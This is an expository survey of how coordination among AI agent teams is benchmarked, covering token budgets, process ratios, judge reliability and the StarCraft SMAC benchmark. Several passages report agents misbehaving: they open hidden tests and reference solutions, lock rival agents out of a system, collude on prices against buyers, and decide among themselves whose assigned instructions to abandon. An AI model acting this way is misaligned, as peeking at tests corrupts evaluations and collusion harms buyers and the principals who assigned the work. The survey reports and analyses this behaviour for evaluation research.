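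Park and colleagues also varied the budget on two games. A single agent with five times the usual number of moves did worse than a team with the same total. But when five agents had to share one agent's usual number of moves, they did worse than that agent. Across the benchmark, separate agents led until each had written about 400,000 tokens.

The benefit also appeared in a task of packing irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. With equal total working time, the best run by a team of three agents scored 0.945, and the best run by a single agent scored 0.883. One agent in the winning team thought of placing each piece where it touched as many others as possible, but its program was slow. A second agent rebuilt the method from the description in the log and made it fast enough for a thorough search. A third extended the idea to the walls of the rectangle. On Terminal-Bench 2.0,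 however, two communicating agents did no better than two separate attempts.

### Why the results disagree

Tasks differ in whether agents have anything new to tell one another. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, every agent starts from the same question, and a message can contain only another agent's reasoning about it. In ARC-AGI-3, agents start with the same information but make different moves, so one may discover a rule the others haven't seen. *PACE* includes a proof that communication can't add information when all agents have the same evidence and no outside feedback. Communication in that case can still be a good or bad use of computation.

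Feedback determines whether an exchange of views tends to correct mistakes or create them. Suppose each round of discussion corrects a share a of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. If a fraction p of the agents are right beforehand, the change in that fraction is

(1 − p)·a − p·b

which is negative when p is greater than a/(a + b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, that point is 67 percent. Agents that are right half the time improve to 55 percent, while agents that are right 80 percent of the time drop to 76. A checker that rejects most harmful changes might lower b to 0.01, and discussion would then help until the agents were right 95 percent of the time.

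This simple model, also from *PACE*, fits several of the results and explains why teams could help weak agents and hurt strong ones. In BenchAgent, Fu and colleagues traced 371 school mathematics problems through ChatEval and found that the team changed 36 correct initial answers to wrong ones and corrected only six wrong answers. Agents playing ARC-AGI-3 can see when they have finished a level, and the packing program receives a score, so they have good reason to abandon a worse method. Park and colleagues believe that weaker feedback explains the result on Terminal-Bench, where agents often can't tell which partial solution is better.

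The size of the token budget also matters, because reading and writing messages uses tokens from the start, while a shared discovery helps only later. A single agent in BenchAgent used about 24,000 tokens per question, a small fraction of the 400,000 that each agent in ARC-AGI-3 wrote before communication gave an advantage.

These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in task, feedback, budget, model and harness all at once. A clearer answer would need an experiment that keeps the task and model fixed and tests several budgets, each with and without feedback.

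### Scoring coordination separately

Some tests try to isolate coordination through the design of their tasks. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduced ALEM, a simulated survival world where agents explore, mine, make tools and fight. Some goals require only ordinary progress, but others require agents to act together. For example, agents may have to strike the same rock at the same moment, or one may have to finish a job within a short time after another starts it. The program places these joint tasks anew in each game, so agents can't memorize them.

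ALEM reports a base score and a coordination score, each as a percentage of the maximum possible reward in its category. A single setting controls how strict the joint tasks are. Raising it leaves the map and the sites of joint tasks unchanged but shortens the time for handovers, requires more agents, and makes it harder to do a job outside one's specialty. Two of the 13 language models tested illustrate why separate scores are useful:

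| Model | Easy: base / coordination | Medium: base / coordination | Hard: base / coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 / 18.0 | 15.1 / 23.4 | 13.8 / 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 / 7.0 | 10.0 / 4.0 | 11.8 / 4.2 |

GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base score at every difficulty, so general weakness at the game can't explain why its coordination score on the hard setting was below that of Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model. Gemini's coordination score on the hard setting was close to the 17.6 percent that agents trained by reinforcement learning reached after a billion steps.

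The coordination score still depends partly on individual skill, because a team that dies early or never makes the right tools can't reach many of the joint tasks. It also depends on what agents are told. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.7 percent on the hard setting when it received only the rules of the underlying game, and 8.8 percent when it also received the rules and cues for joint tasks. Gemini scored higher on medium than on easy, while trained agents' scores fell steadily as difficulty rose, so the difficulty setting doesn't work the same way for language models.

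Users can't tell from a coordination score whether they would be better off with one agent. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving one agent and two agents the same work. Each of its 652 tasks is to add two features to an existing piece of software. For example, one feature might keep an image editable after saving, and the other might make a backup before overwriting a file. The two features in each task change the same part of the program, but an expert has written a version in which they work together.

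In the solo condition, one agent writes both features. In the cooperative condition, each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the software, but the two can message each other. The benchmark then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The solo agent must also get both features right, so the requirement is equally strict in both conditions.

GPT-5 completed 48 percent of the tasks alone and 28 percent as a pair, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 47 percent alone and 26 percent as a pair. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so pairs completed fewer tasks even though they could do more work in total. Turning off messages between the agents did not significantly change the success rate. Messages did reduce editing conflicts, because the agents told each other which lines they would change, but the agents often failed to agree on what the code should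 do.

Splitting the work puts a pair at a disadvantage because neither agent sees the whole assignment. In the conference version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they looked at tasks where each agent could write its own feature when working alone. The best models still failed about half the time as a pair, which largely rules out a lack of programming skill as the explanation. Second, they had pairs of human developers work under the same restrictions. The people completed nine out of ten tasks and the agents about three out of ten, so the restrictions don't make the tasks impossible.

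The project later tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, and found that results depended on how the pair was organized (CooperBench, 2026). One agent completed 56 percent of the tasks, and an ordinary pair completed 51 percent. A pair with a designated leader, a shared task list and a shared notepad completed 61 percent. In trials on about 50 tasks, success fell from 31 tasks to 20 without the task list and to 15 without the notepad, which suggests that these tools helped the pair coordinate.

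The project didn't record token use, so nobody can tell whether the organized pair beat the single agent with the same token budget. After the second agent finished, the leader typically spent another two minutes combining the two features and rerunning the tests. A fairer baseline would give the single agent as many tokens as the pair used in total, including enough for a final round of checking and repair.

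## How is the quality of coordination scored, and when do the scores mislead?

Comparing a team with a single agent shows whether the team was worth the resources it used, but not how well its members worked together. Two teams may repair the same program using the same number of tokens, even though one divided the work sensibly and the other duplicated much of it. To tell such teams apart, researchers measure what happens during a run. Zhang defines five such process measures, each a simple ratio.

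### Five ratios from one run

Suppose a shop owner wants the cheapest supplier for each of 30 parts. An orchestrator gives ten parts to each of three helpers and combines their lists. The team finishes in 16 minutes, while a single agent would need 40. The helpers take 50 actions, but only 30 are relevant to the question. The run uses 200,000 tokens, including 70,000 for delegation, messages and managing tools. Five of the team's 20 messages repeat earlier ones. One helper misreads a price, and the mistake appears in its list, the orchestrator's total and the final recommendation.

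| Measure | Definition | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel speed-up | One agent's time ÷ the team's time | 40/16 = 2.5 |
| Share of useful actions | Helpers' relevant actions ÷ all their actions | 30/50 = 0.6 |
| Protocol overhead | Tokens for coordinating and managing tools ÷ all tokens | 70,000/200,000 = 0.35 |
| Message redundancy | Repeated messages ÷ all messages | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| Error amplification | Later corrupted steps ÷ originally corrupted steps | 3/1 = 3 |

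Times and token counts come from logs. For the other three ratios, a person or a language model must decide which actions were relevant, which messages had the same content, and which later mistakes came from the misread price. The ratios have no obvious best value. For example, a team whose helpers never report back has very little overhead, and a repeated message may be a useful confirmation.

Researchers sometimes use the same name for different quantities. Kim and colleagues define overhead as the extra turns a team takes compared with one agent. If a single agent needed 40 turns and the team 100, the overhead would be 150 percent by their definition and 35 percent by Zhang's. They define redundancy as the average similarity of the agents' outputs, so it rises when agents independently reach the same correct answer. They also report two kinds of error amplification, with values of about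 1.1 to 1.3 for one and 4 to 17 for the other.

A process measure can also become misleading when developers train agents to score well on it. Zhang reports that orchestrators send needless messages when a judge rewards each message.

### Running more agents at once

Gao and colleagues tested ten models as orchestrators in their SwarmBench, which has 400 problems of eight kinds. The orchestrator can't use tools itself and has to create helpers from a shared pool of six smaller models. In one kind of problem, the team must download the right files from a simulated website full of outdated drafts and duplicates. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate orchestrator on six of the eight kinds.

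The researchers measured parallel work in two ways:

parallelism rate = Σ nₖ·Δtₖ / Σ Δtₖ

parallelism gain = (total time of all model and tool calls) / (time on the clock)

Here nₖ is the number of helpers working during interval k, and Δtₖ is the length of that interval. The rate leaves out any time when no helper is working.

Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once, but it gained no more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. To see how this can happen, suppose six helpers work for 4 minutes, and the orchestrator then spends 11 minutes combining their results. The rate is 6 and the gain is (24 + 11)/15 = 2.3. If three helpers work for 12 minutes and the orchestrator needs only 3 minutes to combine their results, the rate falls to 3, but the gain rises to (36 + 3)/15 = 2.6.

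The gain can also mislead, because it adds up the team's own calls instead of timing a single agent. If five helpers each spend a minute downloading the same file at the same time, the gain is 5, although one agent would have finished just as soon. Gao and colleagues write that good orchestration avoids repeated work, but their formula gives repeated work a higher score when the copies run in parallel. Zhang's speed-up would be 1 here, provided someone ran the single agent for comparison.

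Gao and colleagues compared the accuracy of a single agent and a team at equal cost. On long reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 31.3 working alone, while a team it led scored 40.5 on the same budget. Extra spending therefore doesn't explain the team's whole lead. But the team could call on five other models, so some of the lead may come from their different strengths.

### Tracing which actions mattered

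*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more careful version of the share of useful actions. The benchmark has 100 main tasks in an online role-playing game, for teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills. The agents can't see one another's observations, so they coordinate by chat. Each agent takes one action per round, such as harvesting wood, handing over an item or sending a message.

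Their measure, Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE), works backward from the result:

1. A language model identifies the actions that directly achieved the goal, such as crafting a magic staff.
2. Moving back one round at a time, it marks every earlier action that helped make an already marked action possible.
3. CCE is the number of marked actions divided by the number of all actions. A failed task scores 0.

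In one run, a lumberjack handed logs to a woodworker and a wizard so the team could make the sticks and then the staff. Twelve of the team's 27 actions contributed, for a CCE of 0.44.

| Model | Tasks completed | CCE, all tasks | CCE, completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | **52%** | **0.320** | 0.609 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | **0.653** |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.571 |
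| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | about 0.63 |

The last figure for DeepSeek is its overall CCE divided by its success rate. Shu and colleagues conclude that even with the best model, less than a third of the agents' actions contributed to success. That conclusion depends on counting every action in a failed task as useless. In completed tasks, well over half of the actions contributed. DeepSeek ranks last across all tasks but second on completed ones, perhaps because it completed mostly easy tasks.

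CCE requires a full record of the actions and a recognizable moment of success. A game has both, but a jointly written report may have no single action that completes it. The measure also does not count sensible precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, such as guarding against an attack that never came. It is otherwise lenient, because the language model is instructed to mark any action that was even somewhat helpful.

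A high CCE doesn't prove that agents collaborated, because an agent that did the whole job alone without a wasted step would score 1. Shu and colleagues therefore also score each agent by the share of its own actions that contributed. Message counts would be a poor substitute, because Gemini's teams completed more tasks than GPT-5 Mini's while sending 11 messages per task to GPT-5 Mini's 44.

### A network of agents and files

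Researchers can use logs to map how a team communicates, without asking a language model to judge it. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, turned the logs of 1,902 coding runs into networks whose nodes are agents and files. A message links two agents, writing a file links the agent to the file, and reading it links the file to the reader. Each link has a time, a size and an estimated token count. The runs used artificial Python tasks and one to sixteen agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

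In the networks, the best channel depended on the task. When each agent held part of one specification, requiring teams of eight to coordinate through shared files cut their output tokens by about 42 percent. When each agent wrote steps in a chain, the same rule raised output tokens by about 10 percent, because the agents were already passing their work along in files. A low message count was therefore a sign of efficiency on the first task but not on the second.

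The links don't record what the messages contain, so they may not show why a team failed. On an eight-step invoice calculation, teams of two and four agents each succeeded in nine of ten runs, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. The agent calculating the tax had instructions to leave the amounts unrounded, and the agent formatting the invoices had instructions to round once at the end. All ten teams discussed rounding without settling it. The network shows that different agents were responsible for the two steps, but this was true of every pair of neighboring steps, so Destefanis and Aste needed the specification and the transcripts to find the cause.

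A count of links can also include file reads that have nothing to do with coordination. In one set of runs, the average number of file reads rose from 3.3 with four agents to 38.8 with eight, but only about 15 of those 38.8 were reads of the team's own files. In most of the reads, agents opened files outside their workspace, including the hidden tests and the reference solution. The researchers later ran 244 teams with decoys in place of the tests, and agents opened the fake test file in 80 percent of the runs. The true count may be higher, because files that agents open through shell commands leave no link.

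The measurements also vary from one batch of runs to the next. Destefanis and Aste collected two batches of runs for many configurations, using identical prompts and the same model. In one configuration, teams averaged 31.4 messages per run in the first batch and 2.0 in the second. Measurements on the chain task were much more stable. If a benchmark runs each team only once, readers could easily mistake this variation for a difference between teams.

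### Is the group more than its members?

Agents can also coordinate without messages or shared files, and a network of links would not show this coordination. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025; published at ICLR 2026), Riedl looks for it in the agents' behavior.

In one guessing game, ten agents each name a whole number, and the sum must equal a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group, and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If the target is 55 and everyone guesses 5, the sum is 50. If everyone then switches to 6, the sum is 60, so the group can succeed only if its members behave differently.

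One of Riedl's three tests asks whether the state of the whole group predicts its future better than the members do separately. If Vₜ is the group's result in round t and Xₖ,ₜ is what agent k did, the score is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where I is the information, in bits, that one quantity carries about another. Suppose two agents each choose high or low at random, the group's result is whether they match, and this result perfectly predicts the next one. Neither choice alone carries any information about the next result, but the two together carry 1 bit, so S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Now suppose the agents always make the same choice, and that choice is the group's result and again predicts the next one. Each agent then carries the full bit, and S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Perfect unison thus gets a negative score, and a group with both kinds of behavior may score below zero even though its members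 do complement one another.

The other two tests partly make up for this. One looks at pairs of agents and isolates the information about their joint next move that comes only from the two combined. The other checks whether information from three agents predicts the group's result better than information from the best pair among them.

All three tests need many rounds of comparable data on every agent, which a guessing game provides more easily than a software project does. With few rounds, the estimates are too high and can make agents appear coordinated when they aren't. Riedl reduces this risk by sorting the guesses into only two categories and comparing the scores with those of scrambled data. One kind of scrambling mixes up which agent made which guess. Another shifts each agent's guesses in time, which keeps its individual habits but breaks any connection with the other agents' guesses.

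Riedl ran 600 games with three kinds of prompt. He found signs of group-level structure with all three, and the strongest when each agent had a personality profile and instructions to think about what the others might do. But according to his summary, success rates were similar with all three. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) adds that performance improved only when agents both shared the goal and contributed differently. The tests can therefore detect that agents depend on one another, but a benchmark would still have to measure success separately. Riedl doesn't claim that the groups beat a single agent, which could find the target by repeatedly halving the range.

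### Merged changes, vulnerabilities and agreement

Simpler counts can mislead too, as several experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) illustrate. In one of them, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Anthropic recorded the share of proposed code changes that the agents merged into the common program, and how much the agents worked on the same files. If an agent wrote a fraction p of a file, its code-sharing score is

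Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

summed over all files. An agent that wrote all of one file and half of another scores 0.25/1.5 = 0.17. An agent that wrote a tenth of each of several files scores 0.9.

With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but their agents hardly shared any code, so they had few conflicts to resolve. Their high merge rates are therefore weak evidence of better coordination. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of code sharing.

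Keeping to separate files isn't necessarily poor coordination, since human programmers also divide a program to stay out of one another's way. More seriously, neither number reflected the quality of the game. All the models' games, including Sonnet 5's, were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and players couldn't make sense of the interfaces.

In another experiment, a swarm of 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. The agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings, and could search wherever they liked. Anthropic compared them with independent agents, each with a fixed area to search. With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm found about 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the independent agents.

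However, roughly half of the swarm's findings were outside the core directories that the independent agents were confined to. Excluding those findings, the swarm's rate falls to about 4.9 per million, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. The remaining gap could be due to chance, since the independent agents found so few. Most of the swarm's apparent advantage therefore came from searching a larger area, though its choice of where to look may still count in its favor. The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so using both would find more than using either alone.

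Agreement within a group is no safer as a measure, because a group that quickly agrees on the wrong answer would still score well. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents favored the wrong option, and the unshared facts favored the right one, as in the *PACE* experiment with four candidates. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models 17 to 36 percent of the time.

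Agents can also act alike without having coordinated. When 30 copies of one model started on the game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In an experiment with a shared job queue, agents that had no other way to coordinate all adopted the same tactic of constantly resubmitting requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Even a count of settled disputes can mislead. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Some runs ended because one agent locked the others out of the system. In 98 percent of Mythos 5's runs, the agents agreed on a truce. Both outcomes count as settled, so a test has to record how the dispute ended.

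### Scores from language-model judges

CCE depends on a language model's judgment, and so does the coordination score in MultiAgentBench. To check CCE's judge, Shu and colleagues had a person label 84 actions as contributing or not. The person and the judge agreed on 69 of them, or 82 percent. Some agreement is bound to happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The result was 0.64, which corresponds to a chance agreement of about 50 percent. Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with each other about as well (0.66).

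In SwarmBench, a judge gives an orchestrator marks from 0 to 100 for dividing the task, delegating it and combining the results. Gao and colleagues compared these marks with one person's for 50 runs of each kind of problem and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.79. The judge is therefore a reasonable guide to which runs a person would prefer. But the correlations would be the same if the judge gave every run 20 points too many, so its marks are less reliable as absolute scores.

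Shu and colleagues argue that answers to yes-or-no questions about causes are more reproducible than overall marks for teamwork. This is plausible, but their kappa and Gao and colleagues' correlations measure different things on different tasks, so comparing them can't show whether the claim is true. Testing it would require scoring the same runs with both methods.

People also disagree with one another, which makes it harder to say how good a judge should be. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labeled failures in team transcripts. The experts' agreement with one another on whether agents had made up facts was only 0.398, while the judge's agreement with their majority was 0.707. The judge was not necessarily better than an expert, because a majority of four is less erratic than any one of them. *Colosseum* (2026), which uses a judge to detect collusion between agents, makes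 a fairer comparison. It had three people rate 36 transcripts, then left out each person in turn and compared both that person's ratings and the judge's with those of the other two.

Agreement among several judge models is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the judges can share a bias. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), three models scored seven team set-ups on healthcare tasks and all ranked them in the same order, which doesn't rule out a shared bias. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test of workplace tasks that isn't specific to teams, found that two judge models' scores for visual work correlated at 0.87, but the main judge's correlation with people was −0.26, compared with 0.79 on text. The human check covered only 24 visual items, too few to show that the judge's ranking was reversed, but it provides no evidence that the judge shared people's preferences.

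The gaps between models' scores can also change substantially even when the ranking stays the same. All three judges in AgentWorld ranked the four models in the same order. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.088 higher than GPT-5 Mini and was close behind Gemini. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, Haiku scored only 0.020 higher than GPT-5 Mini and was far behind Gemini.

### When coordination hurts someone else

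Even an accurate measure of coordination may reward behavior that nobody outside the team wants. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers compete by setting prices. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and was told to maximize its own profit, so competition should have pushed prices down toward 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

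Anthropic doesn't report how much buyers lost. Suppose, for illustration, that competition would lead to a price of 10.50 and the sellers agree on 15 instead. If buyers still purchase 100 units, they pay 450 more, and the sellers' combined profit rises from 50 to 500. A test that added up the agents' rewards, as the Melting Pot contest did, would record a tenfold improvement. The process measures could also look excellent, because agreeing on a price takes only a few short messages.

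Even without the private channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, since competing sellers of the same product may also end up at the same price. To distinguish collusion from competition, a test would have to compare the price with the wholesale cost or with the price that independent sellers would charge.

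Willingness to cooperate can also make a team easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As that scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent. An agent that acts on a teammate's report is coordinating whether or not the report is true, but this helps only when it is true.

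A peaceful agreement also does not always serve the people who gave the agents their tasks. In several of the language disputes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a speed contest, and the losers gave up their assigned language. This prevented sabotage, but the agents decided among themselves whose instructions to abandon. A benchmark could score such cases by reporting results for users and other affected people separately from the team's success. In the pricing game, that would mean publishing the buyers' costs next to the sellers' profits.

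## What happened when one StarCraft test became the standard for multi-agent learning?

Coordination is easier to score when all the agents have the same goal and anyone can check whether they reached it. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a team of simulated soldiers either destroys the enemy within a time limit or loses. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues complained that most papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning used one-off toy problems, which made real progress hard to measure. The field adopted SMAC as its standard, as they had hoped.

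### What the agents see and do

StarCraft II is a commercial strategy game in which each player builds an economy and commands a whole army. SMAC leaves out the economy and gives each soldier its own agent. On the map 3s_vs_5z, three agents each control a Stalker, which shoots from a distance, and face five Zealots, which fight at close range. Zealots are especially effective against Stalkers, so the agents can win only by "kiting", drawing the enemy into a chase and shooting while staying out of reach. On the map corridor, six Zealots must block a narrow passage so that 24 small, fast Zerglings can't surround them.

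Each agent sees only the area within nine game units of its soldier. It receives the distance, direction, health, shield and type of every soldier in that circle. A teammate outside the circle looks the same as a dead one. The agent can move in four directions, stop, or attack an enemy within six units, but it can't send messages. The training algorithm may use information about the whole map, but during the test each agent can use only what it has observed itself. The game's built-in program controls the enemy with hand-written rules.

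In training, the team earns a reward for the damage it does, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for a victory. The benchmark's score is simpler:

win rate = battles won / battles fought

Samvelyan and colleagues trained each algorithm five times on each map, pausing every 10,000 steps to play 32 test battles. A battle that runs out of time counts as a loss. With only 32 battles per test, a team that wins half its battles in the long run will typically score about 9 percentage points above or below 50 percent by chance.

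### What the shared code made possible

SMAC came with PyMARL, a free program with working versions of five learning algorithms. Researchers with a new algorithm could compare it with those five on the same maps without rebuilding them. Samvelyan and colleagues also published the data from each training run, which later let other researchers check their conclusions.

Two of the five algorithms, VDN and QMIX, deal with the problem of credit. When a team earns a reward, the number doesn't show which agents helped. Both algorithms train each agent a to estimate a value Qₐ for each action it could take, and combine these into a value for the whole team, Q_tot. VDN adds them up:

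Q_tot = Σₐ Qₐ

QMIX combines them with a small neural network, which can give an agent more or less weight depending on the state of the battle. Its one restriction is that the team's value must never fall when an agent's value rises:

∂Q_tot/∂Qₐ ≥ 0

When each agent then picks the action with its own highest value, the resulting joint action also has the highest Q_tot. VDN meets this condition too, but it can represent Q_tot only as a sum of the agents' values.

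On the 14 maps in the 2019 paper, QMIX won 65.3 percent of its battles on average, VDN won 53.4 percent, and agents that learned independently won 31.4 percent. A simple rule that sent the whole team to attack the nearest enemy won 19.1 percent, so the maps required more than concentrating attacks on one enemy at a time.

Researchers then made fast progress. On three of the maps, no algorithm had won more than 3 percent of its battles in 2019. Three years later, *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) reported strong results on every map for both QMIX and a newer method, MAPPO. QMIX dates from 2018, so some of the progress must have come from better settings and longer training rather than from new algorithms. The comparisons also showed, surprisingly, that fairly simple methods matched much more elaborate ones.

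### One algorithm, many published scores

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 papers accepted at conferences between 2016 and 2022 and recorded how each tested its agents. QMIX was the most popular algorithm, but its published win rates on several maps differed widely from paper to paper.

Scores on MMM2, a map on which ten soldiers of three types face twelve, varied partly because papers used different versions of SMAC and trained for different lengths of time. But scores still differed between papers that matched on both, and on every other detail they mentioned. Something the papers left out must explain the rest. Settings such as how much agents explore, or how many simulations run at once, can have a large effect.

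New algorithms usually have to beat QMIX. If one group's version of QMIX is much weaker than another's, the same new algorithm can beat one version and lose to the other.

A third of the papers gave no estimate of uncertainty, so readers couldn't tell whether a lead was due to chance. Many also didn't report how often the agents were tested or how many test battles were run. Roughly 40 percent of the 2021 papers had no ablation study, which removes one part of a method at a time to show which part causes the improvement.

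SMAC was also close to saturation. Gorsane and colleagues collected the best win rate reported each year on each of 14 popular maps. By 2021, the best rate was at or near 100 percent on most maps and between 80 and 90 percent on the rest. These are records, so an ordinary training run may score lower.

### Choosing six of fourteen maps

SMAC includes 23 maps, and the field never agreed on which ones a paper should use. Testing on many maps takes a lot of computing time, and most groups picked a handful. Samvelyan and colleagues needed 8 to 16 hours on one graphics card for each training run, so five runs on each of 14 maps would take 23 to 47 days on a single card for each algorithm.

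Gorsane and colleagues used the original 2019 data to show how the choice of maps can change the result. On all 14 maps, their analysis confirmed that QMIX performed better than VDN and learned faster. They then kept only six maps, which they describe as two easy, two medium and two hard, a common mixture in published papers. On those six, they found no difference in final performance between the two algorithms, and VDN learned faster.

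The win rates in the 2019 paper show how this happened:

| Maps | QMIX | VDN |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | **65.3%** | 53.4% |
| MMM2, 27m_vs_30m and 2c_vs_64zg | **58.7%** | 7.3% |
| The other 11 | **67.1%** | 66.0% |
| The six that Gorsane and colleagues kept | 57.7% | **59.2%** |

Nearly all of QMIX's lead comes from three maps, and the six leave out all three. On the remaining maps, the two algorithms are about equally good.

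The number of ways to choose six maps from 14 is

14! / (6! · 8!) = 3,003

VDN has the higher average published win rate in 107 of these sets, or 3.6 percent. A group that chose its maps at random would therefore rarely reverse the result, and the reanalysis gives no reason to think that QMIX's lead in 2019 was an accident. But a group that chose its maps after seeing the scores could pick any of the 107 sets that favor the weaker algorithm, and readers of the finished paper couldn't tell how the group had chosen. Gorsane and colleagues demonstrate this danger but don't show that any particular group chose its maps this way.

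### Training and testing on the same map

SMAC has no held-out test. Researchers usually train and test agents on the same map, where the same soldiers start in the same places and face the same scripted enemy. The ranking of ImageNet models held up on new images, but that gives little reason to expect SMAC rankings to hold up under new conditions.

SMAC agents practice for millions of steps on the same test that scores them, which is a more basic problem than the overuse of a test set. A team with a high score may have learned only how to win one particular battle, whereas an image classifier with a high score must at least be able to recognize new photographs from the same source.

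The score is still useful for measuring how well an algorithm can learn a given task and for comparing algorithms fairly on that ability. But many people took the results as evidence for a much broader claim, that agents had learned to coordinate with limited information. Gorsane and colleagues point out that many multi-agent algorithms are very sensitive to small changes in the environment and often fail on tasks they haven't trained on.

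### Winning with little more than a clock

Ellis and colleagues, a group that included several of SMAC's original makers, tested directly whether agents needed to watch the battle at all. An ordinary agent chooses its action at step t from everything it has observed so far:

aₜ = π(o₁, o₂, …, oₜ)

They trained other agents that received only their own number i and the current time step:

aₜ = π(i, t)

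Such an agent has an "open-loop" policy. It can't see teammates or enemies, so it can only learn what to do at each time step, such as walking east at step 5 and attacking enemy number 2 at step 12. If a battle always starts the same way and every action always has the same effect, some fixed list of actions is as good as any strategy, but such a list should fail if battles vary enough.

On four maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, MAPPO agents that observed only the timestep did as well as agents with normal observations. On others, such as 8m_vs_9m, they did much worse but still won often. Ellis and colleagues then tried QMIX with the same restriction on the maps that the restricted MAPPO agents hadn't fully solved. There were only four maps on which neither algorithm could learn a good policy without seeing the battle: corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

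The three maps behind QMIX's lead over VDN are not among those four, and blind agents had at least some success on all three. QMIX's lead was still real, because in 2019 it had learned something on these maps that VDN had not. But the lead is weaker evidence that QMIX was better at cooperating under limited information, because the maps didn't strictly require agents to use what they saw.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers took trained QMIX teams and tried to predict the value Q_tot from the time step alone. On all but one of the maps tested, the typical error was less than 12 percent of the average value. Battles unfolded so regularly that the researchers could predict most of what QMIX had learned about them from the time step.

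### Random soldiers and positions

SMACv2 makes each battle different by randomizing the soldiers and their starting positions. It draws the soldiers from three types, with fixed probabilities. In some battles, the agents' soldiers start scattered on one side of the map, and the enemies mirror their positions on the other. In the rest, the agents' soldiers start in the center with enemies around them. SMACv2 also gives each type its own sight and attack ranges, while SMAC used the same ranges for all soldiers.

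Agents are therefore tested in battles they haven't seen, although the soldiers and positions are drawn with the same probabilities as in training. An ImageNet model is tested in roughly the same way, on new photographs from the same source as its training data.

Scores dropped sharply on the new version. Ellis and colleagues trained four algorithms for 10 million steps each, five times the usual amount on SMAC. The agents won roughly half their battles when both sides had equal numbers, but very few when 20 agents faced 23 enemies. The open-loop agents failed to learn a good policy on any map, which is strong evidence that agents could no longer succeed by memorizing battles. QMIX generally did a little better than MAPPO, but MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped, and each result comes from only three training runs.

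It is less clear whether the new version, SMACv2, also makes agents depend on one another's information. In *GlobeDiff*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut each agent's sight range from 9 to 3 and found that MAPPO's win rate dropped by only 0.03. They concluded that agents still saw nearly everything they needed. To study limited information, they modified the benchmark to hide enemies' type and health from agents.

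Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined the question in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, using 37 tasks from several benchmarks. Twelve of these were SMAC-style maps rebuilt in SMAX, a simulator that doesn't need the StarCraft game. They first compared agents that could remember earlier observations with agents that reacted only to the current one. Memory improved results on all 12 SMAX maps, but on only 43 percent of the 37 tasks overall. In this respect, the StarCraft tests look better than most other benchmarks.

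They then measured whether one agent's observations help predict what a teammate does next, beyond what the teammate's own observations reveal. If so, agents hold private information that matters to the team. They found such information on six of nine old-style maps and two of three new-style maps, the same proportion. The redesign had no visible effect on this measure, though three maps are too few to be conclusive and other algorithms might behave differently.

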